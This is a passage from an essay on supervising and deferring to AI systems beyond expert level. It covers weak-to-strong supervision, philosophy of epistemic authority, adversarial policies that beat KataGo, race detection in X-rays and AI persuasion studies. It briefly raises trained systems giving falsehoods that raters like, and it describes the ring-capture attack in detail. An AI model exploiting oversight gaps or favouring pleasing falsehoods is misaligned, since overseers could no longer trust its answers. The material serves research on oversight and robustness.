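The researchers tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, a Gemini model split the task into parts, suggested answers to those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater. The raters' overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on those that Gemini got wrong. With Sonnet's help, they corrected about 280 of its errors, down from about 500. They made up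 for this by agreeing with Sonnet more often when it was right, which does not improve on Sonnet's own answers.

The raters were not randomly assigned to conditions, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. Still, some details suggest that the assistance was a cause. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, raters seldom chose the right one. On a set of questions about lies, only 11% of those who picked from the list in such cases picked the right answer. On a set about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself, so the raters had little to do except approve its work.

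Shi and colleagues also collected both answers and let a program choose between them, mostly based on confidence. Even the best rules did slightly worse on average than always using whichever source was better overall. Shi and colleagues suggest asking raters for their own judgement before they see any advice, or showing them evidence without the AI's verdict. An earlier fact-checking study found that raters who saw search results and evidence but no verdict relied on the AI more appropriately. This fits the results on debate, where a specific objection helped judges who then checked it.

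### From stand-ins to systems beyond all humans

An experiment with a small gap in ability between supervisor and model can show that a method is bad. If assistance makes raters repeat the mistakes of a model about as accurate as they are, it is unlikely to help them find the subtler mistakes of a much better one. Researchers can also use small gaps to compare methods and learn which kinds of supervisor error a student picks up.

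It is harder to infer that a method that works across a small gap will work across a large one. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their own results may be too optimistic. First, their large models had learned from human writing that included many examples of people doing the tasks well, so the right behaviour was probably easy to bring out. In most fields, nobody has written examples of superhuman performance. Second, a future system will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so it could easily copy human errors. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting a much smaller model's output.

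The second reason is particularly important because one of the study's most hopeful findings depends on it. Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors, and if that trend continued, a superhuman system might repeat few of ours. But the trend may only show that a large model finds a small model's mistakes hard to learn. Human mistakes may be easier to learn, because they have reasons and patterns and are common in the training data.

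Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against the right answers many times during development, as well as for the final score, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end. Different methods worked best for language, chess and preferences, and none worked everywhere. Someone supervising a system more capable than any human would have to choose a method without knowing which of these cases theirs resembled.

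They also couldn't calculate the gap recovered, since you need the right answers to measure both the result and the ceiling. They could only observe how often the system disagrees with its supervisor, which doesn't determine how accurate the system is. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes/no questions, and the system disagrees with it on 30%. The system is 100% accurate if the supervisor is wrong in every disagreement, but only 40% accurate if the supervisor is right in every one.

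Researchers could test supervision of stronger systems more realistically in fields where the right answers can be checked even though no person can produce them. For example, amateur chess players could supervise a superhuman engine in seven-piece endgames, and endgame tables could be used to judge the results, as experts do in a sandwiching experiment. Forecasters could supervise a system that predicts events better than they do, and researchers could score the predictions a few months later. If a method worked in several such fields where the system was far stronger than its supervisors, that would be much better evidence than success with a small model supervising a large one.

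Success on checkable problems would still leave open whether the method works where nobody can check the answers. The features that make an answer checkable may also make the system that produced it easier to supervise. A chess player who doubts an engine's move can play on and see what happens, and a judge who doubts a critic's claim about a program can run the program. Doctors who doubt an unusual treatment plan have no such check, so a method's success in chess might be weak evidence that it would work for them.

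## When to defer to a system that knows more

A doctor who can't check a system's answer still has to decide how much weight to give it. Philosophers have long studied this decision when the answer comes from another person. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) defines two people as epistemic peers in a field if they have roughly equal knowledge and competence in it. One is an epistemic authority for the other if she is in a substantially better position to find the truth. Someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. By these definitions, an expert-level system is roughly a peer of the best specialists, while a system far beyond expert level could be an authority for all of them.

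In a well-known example of peer disagreement from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Most people think both should become much less confident and do the sum again. Some philosophers object that if the first friend calculated correctly, she still has a good reason to believe $43. But people who make a mistake usually feel just as sure as people who don't, so the objection gives her little help in deciding what to do.

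The calculation that measures the value of overrides also shows how a peer differs from an authority. Suppose a specialist answers 90% of yes/no questions correctly, her errors are independent of the system's, and she has no other evidence about a particular answer.

| System's accuracy | Chance the system is right if they disagree | Chance the system is right if they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 98.8% |
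| 99% | 91.7% | 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.99% |

When an expert disagrees with a system that is about as reliable as she is, their opinions cancel out, and she has a good reason to look again or ask someone else. But if the system is right 99.9% of the time, her disagreement lowers the chance that it is right by less than one percentage point.

### Replacing your own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks we should go further and stop counting our own opinion at all. Her pre-emption thesis, from her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, is that an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons rather than adding to them. I should treat someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. If the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had a reason to believe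 the opposite too. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense.

The main argument for pre-emption comes from the political philosopher Joseph Raz. If an authority is right more often than I am, I can match her record by always following her. If I sometimes follow my own opinion instead, I will do worse unless I can tell when she is wrong.

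This is a good argument about which answer to accept, but it doesn't settle how confident to be. A specialist who weighs her own opinion against the 99% system's will still accept the system's answer in every disagreement, so she will be right exactly as often as if she had ignored her own opinion. But she will know that the system has a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong when they disagree, and about 1 in 900 when they agree. Under pre-emption, she would put the chance at 1 in 100 in both cases. That difference could affect whether she orders another scan.

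Defenders of pre-emption reply that adding your own reasons risks counting them twice, because the authority has probably considered them already. If a faint shadow on the scan makes the specialist doubt the system's answer, but the system has already given the shadow its proper weight, the shadow should not lower her confidence in the answer. Pre-emption is right when the authority has all your evidence and uses it at least as well as you would. This condition is close to Arbital's stricter definition of efficiency, which even chess engines don't quite meet relative to grandmasters.

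Authorities often lack some of your evidence. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully calculated a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called it nonsense and told him to take another route at 5,500 feet. He gave no reason and took off, and Bocheński followed him. The instructor probably hadn't considered the calculations, but he knew the route by heart, so his disagreement was still good evidence that Bocheński had left something out.

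In another example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear evening and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann, who defend pre-emption, say that she may rely on her eyes because the question is no longer within the astronomer's special domain. Jäger replies that by this reasoning the astronomer would also lose his authority if she did see the comet, which is absurd. Both sides still agree that in practice she should trust her eyes. Likewise, a nurse who sees the wrong patient's name on a scan can trust what she sees, even if the system is better than she is at reading scans.

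### Lackey's objection

Jennifer Lackey argues in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that we should never believe anything pre-emptively. In later work, she considers people who grow up among terrorists or white supremacists. They may sincerely judge that their leaders are more likely to find the truth than they are. If they then replace all their own reasons with the leaders' beliefs, they have no way left to discover that the leaders are wrong.

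One reply is that such leaders are not authorities, because an authority must actually be better placed to find the truth, and these leaders' followers only believe that they are. Jäger accepts this definition but points out that it doesn't help people who have picked the wrong authorities. Grundmann suggests that a layperson can still check whether other authorities disagree, whether the claim contains a logical mistake, and whether it conflicts with what other fields have established. If your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills a day, you don't need a medical degree to stop treating her as an authority. These checks will miss some bad authorities, especially in a community where everyone repeats the same falsehoods.

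Hexsel defends a narrower version of pre-emption, under which people may rationally disagree with authorities only in a limited range of cases, and argues that it does not leave them vulnerable to predatory experts. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), Zagzebski replies to critics that people cannot step outside their own minds, and that their only test of a belief is whether it survives careful reflection on everything else they believe and experience. That may be true, but someone whose community has shaped all her beliefs could pass this test and still be badly wrong.

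Jäger also objects that pre-emption neglects understanding. A good teacher wants students to see which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than replace those reasons with her conclusions. This objection matters more with a very strong system, because its users may know too little to follow any explanation it gives.

### Artificial authorities

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that the objections to pre-emption are stronger when the authority is an AI. A system's good record may lead users to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. The system may not show doubt when it is unsure. And if it gives no reasons for its answer, a doctor who adopts that answer gives up her own reasons without getting any in return.

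Some systems, such as AlphaFold, give confidence estimates with their answers. But these estimates can be wrong in the same cases as the answers, so Lange's worry still applies.

Lange proposes that users should defer to a system with a demonstrated advantage unless one of four conditions holds:

1. The question is outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
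3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a "total evidence" view, in which the user adds the system's answer to their other reasons. But if none of the conditions holds, the user defers, so in practice the rule looks more like pre-emption with exceptions. That may be a good thing, since people are bad at weighing their own opinion against a better one, and a short list of exceptions is easier to follow.

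Once a system is far beyond expert level, no person is comparably reliable, so only another system could meet the third condition. People can still use the fourth, as long as they know what information the system had. A hospital can record that a program was given an X-ray but not the patient's blood tests, even if nobody understands how the program analyzes X-rays.

### How a novice chooses between experts

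People need some way to tell who deserves deference. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two human experts disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Some of these lose most of their value when no human is competent to judge a system's answers.

Goldman thought novices might notice that one expert answers every objection quickly while the other struggles, even if they can't fully follow the arguments. With language models, quick answers are very weak evidence of being right, because the models can defend a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Their arguments are still useful where something else can check them, as Lean's kernel checks a formal proof.

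Agreement from other experts counts only if they would probably have disagreed had the first expert been wrong. As Goldman points out, a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's word if they would repeat anything he said. If two systems are each right on 99% of yes/no questions and make independent errors, their agreement puts the odds that they are right at 9,801 to 1. If the second always copies the first, the odds stay at 99 to 1. Different companies' models often learn from similar data by similar methods, so the true odds are probably in between. People can estimate them by counting how often two models make the same mistake on questions with known answers.

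Credentials normally rest on the judgement of people competent to assess the expert. If nobody is competent to assess a system's answers, an inspector can still certify the system's track record by confirming that its developer tested it on fresh cases and reported every failure.

People can also check for conflicts of interest without understanding how the system works. They can ask whether its developer profits when it recommends more treatment, or whether the hospital bought it to save money. The system itself has no financial stake, but its training may have rewarded something other than accuracy.

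Track records are the most reliable grounds for deferring to a system. In Goldman's example, a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the predicted eclipse arrives on time. Novices can also check weather forecasts and diagnoses of tumours that later become obvious. But a system can't build a track record on treatments that doctors refuse to try, as in Manheim's example.

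### Trusting a process nobody can follow

Computational reliabilism is the view that people can be justified in believing a computer's results without following how it reached them, as long as the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. They call a process epistemically opaque to a person who can't access and check all the steps that justify its result. For many simulations, no human could do this. If a weather simulation takes a million billion steps, checking one per second would take a person over 30 million years.

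Durán and Formanek say that people can establish a process's reliability from outside it, and they name four sources of that reliability. The first is verification and validation, or checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result holds when people change the model. The third is the history of successes and failures with similar methods, and the fourth is expert knowledge.

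"Grounds for Trust: Essential Epistemic Opacity and Computational Reliabilism" bases trust in computer simulations on four sources: verification and validation, robustness tests, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. It suggests that much of this view extends to other uses of computers if suitable methods are available. But the four sources provide less support for trusting a neural network far beyond expert level than for trusting a weather simulation. People can check the simulation's code against known physical equations, whereas no equation specifies what a scan-reading network should answer. Expert knowledge also helps less once the network has passed the experts. This leaves validation, robustness tests and history, which are mostly evidence of how the network has performed so far.

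Another difficulty is deciding which process has to be reliable. A program might be right on 99% of all X-rays, 80% of X-rays of patients with metal implants, and 60% of those from one old machine. If a patient with an implant is X-rayed on that machine, her X-ray belongs to all three groups, and reliabilism provides no rule for choosing which percentage her doctor should go by. The narrowest group is usually the most relevant, but it also has the fewest past cases from which to estimate reliability.

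In 2021 Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the view to medicine, arguing that trust in an algorithm depends on its reliability and doesn't necessarily require transparency. Some medical ethicists have resisted relying on accuracy alone. One reason is Lange's concern about doctors who adopt a diagnosis without knowing what the system based it on. These doctors can't explain the diagnosis to the patient or notice when it rests on something irrelevant. Rosalind McDougall raised a different objection in 2019, that a system that ranks treatments may build in a view about what matters to patients. Suppose treatment A gives a 60% chance of surviving five years and B gives 55%, but A often causes permanent numbness in the hands. A pianist might reasonably choose B, and the system has no authority over that choice even if it predicts survival perfectly.

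The first objection seems less serious than the second. The ethicist Alex London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for many decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. Opacity is a drawback, but a patient may reasonably prefer an accurate diagnosis that nobody can explain to a less accurate one that comes with reasons. The second objection would remain even if the system were perfectly accurate and transparent. A hospital can largely address it by having the system report the likely outcomes of each treatment and leaving the choice to the patient.

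### Predicting the result but not the moves

People can sometimes predict what a stronger system will achieve without predicting how. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move yourself. You can't, but you can still predict that it will beat you. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* describes how, as a chess program improves, we become surer of the final result but less sure of its next move. The wiki calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a story about a character much more intelligent than himself.

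The page *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the idea with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each move, you estimate the probability that Deep Blue would choose each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your predictions of the next move are the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

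When a system is much stronger than you, an answer that looks wrong to you is only weak evidence that the system has made a mistake. If Deep Blue makes a chess move that you thought was bad, you have probably missed something, whereas if RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, makes the same move, the move is probably just bad.

This reasoning depends on knowing what the system is trying to achieve. Deep Blue's programmers knew it was trying to win. If someone had set an equally strong program to lose as quickly as possible, its surprising moves would have been good ways of losing. Suppose a hospital's system chooses treatments to minimise deaths within 30 days. If it is very capable, the doctors can expect even an odd recommendation to reduce deaths within 30 days. But some patients who survive that long might die on day 40, after a month of painful treatment they wouldn't have wanted.

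Greater ability makes this problem worse, because the system gets better at achieving the wrong goal. It is also often harder to know a trained system's goal than it was to know Deep Blue's. If developers trained a chatbot on people's ratings, a surprising answer might be a truth that people had missed or a falsehood that raters would like. Vingean uncertainty therefore supports deference only if there is separate evidence that the system has the goal its users want.

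Even when we know a system's goal, its competence is uneven. *Vingean uncertainty* describes how we could recognise an alien machine as the work of superhuman engineers from its efficient design, even if we didn't know its purpose. But brilliant work in most of the machine would not prove that every part was sound.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

A superhuman Go program can lose to a poor player, even though Go should be an easy case for deference because the goal is clear and the track record is excellent. KataGo, a free program first released in 2019, was far stronger than any human, and many professionals used it to analyse their games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, which won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it while KataGo was using enough search to be superhuman. The trained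 program was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs.

Wang and colleagues trained the attacker by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could also query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's reply to each move. The training used less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the first version of the attacker learned to trick it into ending the game too early. After the researchers blocked this with a simple rule and repeated the training, the attacker found a more serious weakness.

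In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then gradually surrounded the ring. Human players can easily see the danger and save the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the threat only one move before the capture. Extra search helped only a little. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

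Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player who co-wrote the paper, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without computer help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

The same trick worked against other leading programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Fine Art. Agreement between systems can therefore mislead. If several of these programs had judged a ring of stones to be safe, a novice might have taken their agreement as strong evidence, even though the programs shared a blind spot.

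KataGo's developer, David Wu, gave a likely explanation in the comments on *Beyond the Board*. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and these rings rarely occur there. They also come in a huge number of variations, depending on the size of the ring, the space inside it and the strength of the surrounding groups. KataGo saw too few examples to learn them well, and what it had learned from ordinary fights did not carry over.

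### What defences achieved

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, which KataGo's developers adopted in December 2022, was to start a small share of the program's training games from ring positions. The second was to train an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

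| Defence | Against earlier attacks | Wins by a new attacker when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training | Did not lose to the original attacker | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few per cent of games | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% to the original attacker, with less search | 78% |

All three of these new attackers used rings. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness. KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason and could not recapture because of a rule against repeating a position. This attacker won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version, though only when KataGo used much less search. Wu thinks KataGo never learned to account for the rule because the rule almost never affects which move is right.

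The defences did make attacks take more computing. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Defending against a fixed attack also took little computing, but attackers could find a slightly different one. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that a faster way to generate varied attacks might eventually make training against them succeed.

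We don't know whether human champions have similar weaknesses, because nobody can play millions of practice games against a frozen copy of one. In that sense the search for the attack was unfair to KataGo, but that doesn't explain the results after someone had found it. People could learn the attack by reading a few games, and a novice who heard about it once could defend against it. A human champion who lost to it twice would change how she played, whereas KataGo repeated the mistake until its developer retrained it.

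### What a track record can miss

KataGo's record before the attacks was accurate, but it measured average performance in games where nobody was aiming at its weakness in ring positions. If a system has no serious failures in *n* independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 ordinary games, that upper limit is about 1 in 1,000, but it applies only if future games resemble past ones. If ring positions decide one ordinary game in 100,000, they will hardly affect a program's record, but an opponent who knows about them can produce one in every game.

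A system's track record is a less reliable guide when people can choose cases to fool it. Tumours don't adapt to a scan-reading program, so its average accuracy is a reasonable guide if the patients and scanners stay similar. A program that detects bank fraud or computer break-ins faces people who look for whatever it misses, so its past success is a much weaker guide to how it will do once they have studied it.

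Rare failures matter even without an opponent if they do serious damage and are hard to notice. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* gives the example of a structural calculation that looks fine for a building that will collapse in the first storm. It also cites the economist Joshua Gans, who compares using AI to crossing a river on planks, some of them wobbly. The wobbly planks are much less dangerous if you know where they are. After Wang and colleagues' work, a Go player could keep following KataGo's advice in ordinary positions and ignore it when a large ring of stones was in danger. Before that, KataGo had been public for about three years, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weakness.

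### What models detect in X-rays

In the Go attacks, people could see something that the system missed. It can also be a problem when a system detects something that people miss. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary image models could learn to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists widely believe people can hardly do.

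The researchers measured performance by the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. They also did well on images from hospitals that had not supplied their training data.

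Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation but could not find a specific feature that accounted for the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, patients' diagnoses at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build only about 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include bone, made little difference. In most cases one-ninth of an X-ray worked almost as well as the whole. The models still performed well on filtered images in which people could no longer make out any anatomy.

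This ability may not extend to every kind of medical data. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that predictions of race from heart ultrasound videos were much less accurate and transferred poorly between hospitals. The models seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. But Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models could learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

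A model that can detect race won't necessarily use it to diagnose disease, but it might do so without anyone noticing. Suppose doctors missed a disease more often in Black patients, and a developer trained a model on those doctors' diagnoses. The model could learn that a scan from a Black patient is less likely to show the disease, and so repeat the doctors' bias. An earlier study that Gichoya and colleagues cite found that chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients, though it doesn't show that detecting race was the cause.

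A radiologist who reviewed the model's answers one at a time would be unlikely to spot a racial bias, because she can't see the signal behind it. Better average accuracy could also hide the bias. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, 800 of them white and 200 Black. Radiologists miss 8% of each group, or 64 white patients and 16 Black patients. A model that misses 32 white patients and 28 Black patients makes fewer errors overall, 60 instead of 80, but it misses more of the Black patients.

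A hospital can find this pattern by comparing the model's error rates between groups, even if it doesn't understand how the model works. But it needs to know who actually had the disease. If it scores the model against the same doctors' diagnoses, a model that copies their bias will look accurate for everyone. Later biopsies or follow-up scans would be better evidence, if doctors order them equally often for both groups.

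## What a further gain means below and above the human level

As a system approaches expert level, each improvement mainly makes expert work cheaper and more plentiful. Suppose a translator charges $100 to translate a page, or $60 to fix a program's draft of it. If a better program makes so few mistakes that fixing a page costs $10, many people who could never have afforded $60 can now have their letters and manuals translated, though the translations are no better than what a translator could have produced alone.

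An improvement that takes a system past the experts changes who should decide when they disagree. Take an expert who is right on 90% of yes/no questions and whose errors are independent of the system's. If the system improves from 75% to 85%, she is still right in 61% of their disagreements, so she should keep the final say. If it improves by another ten points, to 95%, the system is right in 68% of them, so its answer should stand by default.

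A system far beyond expert level can produce results that nobody could have obtained at any price. The tables of seven-piece chess endings include a position in which one side can force mate in 549 moves, a win no human player would have found. The win is useless in practice, because the other player could claim a draw long before the end. According to Live Science, AI could similarly generate hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem that lead nowhere. When proofs are plentiful, progress is limited by the ability to judge which results matter.

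The Riemann proof is a far more valuable result, but it is harder to show that no person could have found it. Mathematicians had failed for 167 years, but if Masullo's draft is correct, a person did find a proof without AI. Still, specialists' reactions suggest that the result came far ahead of expectations. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said he had never thought he would live to see. He called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking", according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

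### How long AI took to cross the human range

If AI usually takes decades to get from beginner level to the level of the best humans, people have time to adapt to each of these effects. AI Impacts has estimated how long this progress took in several fields.

| Task | Beginner level | Level of the best humans | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Checkers | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
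| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

In the video game StarCraft, AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level, according to AI Impacts (2020).

The dates are less certain than they look. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) calls its own data somewhat unreliable. It dates superhuman checkers to a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because he had cancer. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) infers the date for Go. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May 2017, but the match's three games were too few to show that it was stronger overall. By October, a new version had won 89 of 100 games against the old one. Grace reasons that if the old version would have beaten Ke in more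 than 11% of games, the new one would have beaten him in more than half. That holds only if the gain against the old version carries over to games against people.

The figure for photographs differs from the others, and the human baseline may explain part of the difference. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimated untrained performance from just five people (including its own researchers), whose accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%. The "best human", with an error rate of 5.1%, was the better of two people who had learned the categories for a research project. If thousands of people had devoted their lives to sorting ImageNet photographs, as they have to chess, the best human score might well be higher, and AI might well have taken longer to cross the human range.

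The time a crossing takes depends on the speed of progress as well as the width of the human range. Suppose the best people at some task are ten times as productive as beginners. A system whose productivity doubles every ten years takes 33 years to get from the beginners' level to that of the best. If its productivity doubles every year, it takes a little over three. So the crossing time alone doesn't show how wide the range is.

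### Whether the human range is small

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for his warnings about AI, argues in *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences) that people overestimate how much human minds differ. We imagine intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein. He thinks the two men would be at almost the same point on a line that included mice, chimpanzees and possible future machines, because their brains have the same parts and differ by at most some minor adjustments. Others have concluded that an AI that reaches the level of a dull person will soon pass Einstein.

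AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives several reasons to doubt this. In the fields it examined, AI mostly improved gradually across the human range, often over decades. The best people also seem to be many times better than mediocre ones at some tasks. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous.

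AI Impacts also questions whether the similarity of human brains means that the differences in their ability are easy to engineer. You can often make a machine worse by breaking a random part, but that doesn't mean it was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. If people differ mainly because each of us carries different harmful mutations, their differences are little evidence of how hard it is to build a better mind. AI Impacts concludes that human variation is weak evidence for either fast or slow AI progress, which seems right.

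Its evidence from games also only partly answers Yudkowsky, who was comparing general intelligence across possible brain designs. For most of those 49 years, chess programs were instead special-purpose software that people improved by hand. The forum post *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* argues that the history of AI has not confirmed his picture, and predicts that AI will also move slowly through the human range in driving, though it says AI may have gone from subhuman to far better than people very quickly at generating art.

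Mathematics now looks like a much more important case of AI passing quickly through the human range. In late 2022 the original ChatGPT often got long multiplications wrong. By December 2024, OpenAI's o3 was excelling at a hard American competition for teenagers, as Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, recalled in an essay summarised by Business Today. The Riemann proof came less than two years later.

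Experts expected only some of this. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that within a few years AI would go through the literature and solve thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile. Hundreds of long-standing problems have been resolved since September 2026. But 35 days before Alpöge's announcement, Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050", according to thezvi. In July, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof in the 2040s, and the week before the announcement they expected one in 2035.

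One partial result shows how much the pace has changed. Over more than fifty years, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros obey the Riemann hypothesis. Earlier in 2026, Claude raised that share to 67.2% within weeks, according to ČT24's *AI zkusila vyřešit Riemannovu hypotézu. Výsledek naznačuje, jak může brzy vypadat věda*. Alpöge's proof then covered every zero.

This fits the small-range view better than the games do, since general-purpose models went from poor arithmetic to historic proofs in about four years. But it doesn't settle the matter, because companies also spent far more on these models than anyone spent on chess programs. AI also may not have crossed the whole human range in mathematics, since Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann proof and even the best model in the Erdős test failed on nearly all the problems. If the range is small for general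 systems, the same models should cross it about as fast in other fields, including those where progress has been slow.

### How much room there is above people

The value of a further gain depends on how much room for improvement the domain has. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, written when GPT-4 was new, compares computers with people in several domains. Computers are better at multiplying large numbers by an astronomical factor. In chess the gap is much smaller. Even with vast amounts of time for analysis, engines mostly choose openings that people have used for decades, and the post claims that an engine couldn't beat the human champion without its queen. (Leela has since beaten masters after giving up its queen for a knight, but in fast games.) At the time, computers were still worse than people at writing novels and large programs.

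The post uses this to suggest that computers will have a smaller advantage on more complex and open-ended tasks. One explanation is that computers hadn't got far yet. The other is that complex problems have so many possibilities that extra intelligence soon brings diminishing returns, and the best people are already near the limit. The recent results in mathematics count against the second explanation, at least in that field, because finding a proof that had eluded people for 167 years is about as open-ended as a problem with a definite answer can be.

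Mathematics has unusually large room for improvement because nothing outside the problem limits the solver. A theorem doesn't depend on luck, and it doesn't change when someone tries to prove it. In many other domains, results are limited by luck, by how the problem changes in response to the solver, or by both.

Chance limits forecasters. Let *p* be the best probability that anyone could give for an event on the available evidence, and *f* the probability that a forecaster gives. The forecaster's expected Brier score, for which lower is better, is

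*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

Skill cannot reduce the first part. If *p* is 30%, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21. An expert who says 40% expects 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 50% expects 0.25. The expert's score is already three-quarters of the way from the uninformed score to the perfect one, and a perfect system would improve on it by less than 5%.

The difference would also take a long time to notice. If every question were like this one and the outcomes were independent, testers would need about 660 questions to tell the perfect system from the expert by the usual statistical standard. The best-known forecasting tournament, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015, had about 500. Tournaments can still find real differences in skill, and a small group of "superforecasters" consistently did better than others. But a system could forecast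 as well as possible in such a tournament without scoring clearly better than the best people.

The ceiling on forecasting accuracy can rise if a system finds new evidence. Someone who sees troops gathering at a border can estimate the probability of war better than someone who has only read the newspapers. A system might therefore gain more from gathering information than from reasoning better about what everyone already knows.

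### An AI against debaters and canvassers

In persuasion, the limit is how other people respond. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they had talked to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

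The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find the most persuasive. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The best could win up to £1,000.

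| Who did the persuading | Shift in agreement compared with control (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 winners of the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 12.9 |

The AI models shifted people's opinions about one and a half times as much as the elite debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI average.

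Debaters were coached in two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Because the extra effort didn't close the gap, this result meets part of the definition of "far beyond expert level". In chess, by contrast, elite players have had years to learn from engines. Bilalic and Vaci (2024) analysed 2.8 million of these players' decisions in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* and write that AI has arguably enhanced human performance.

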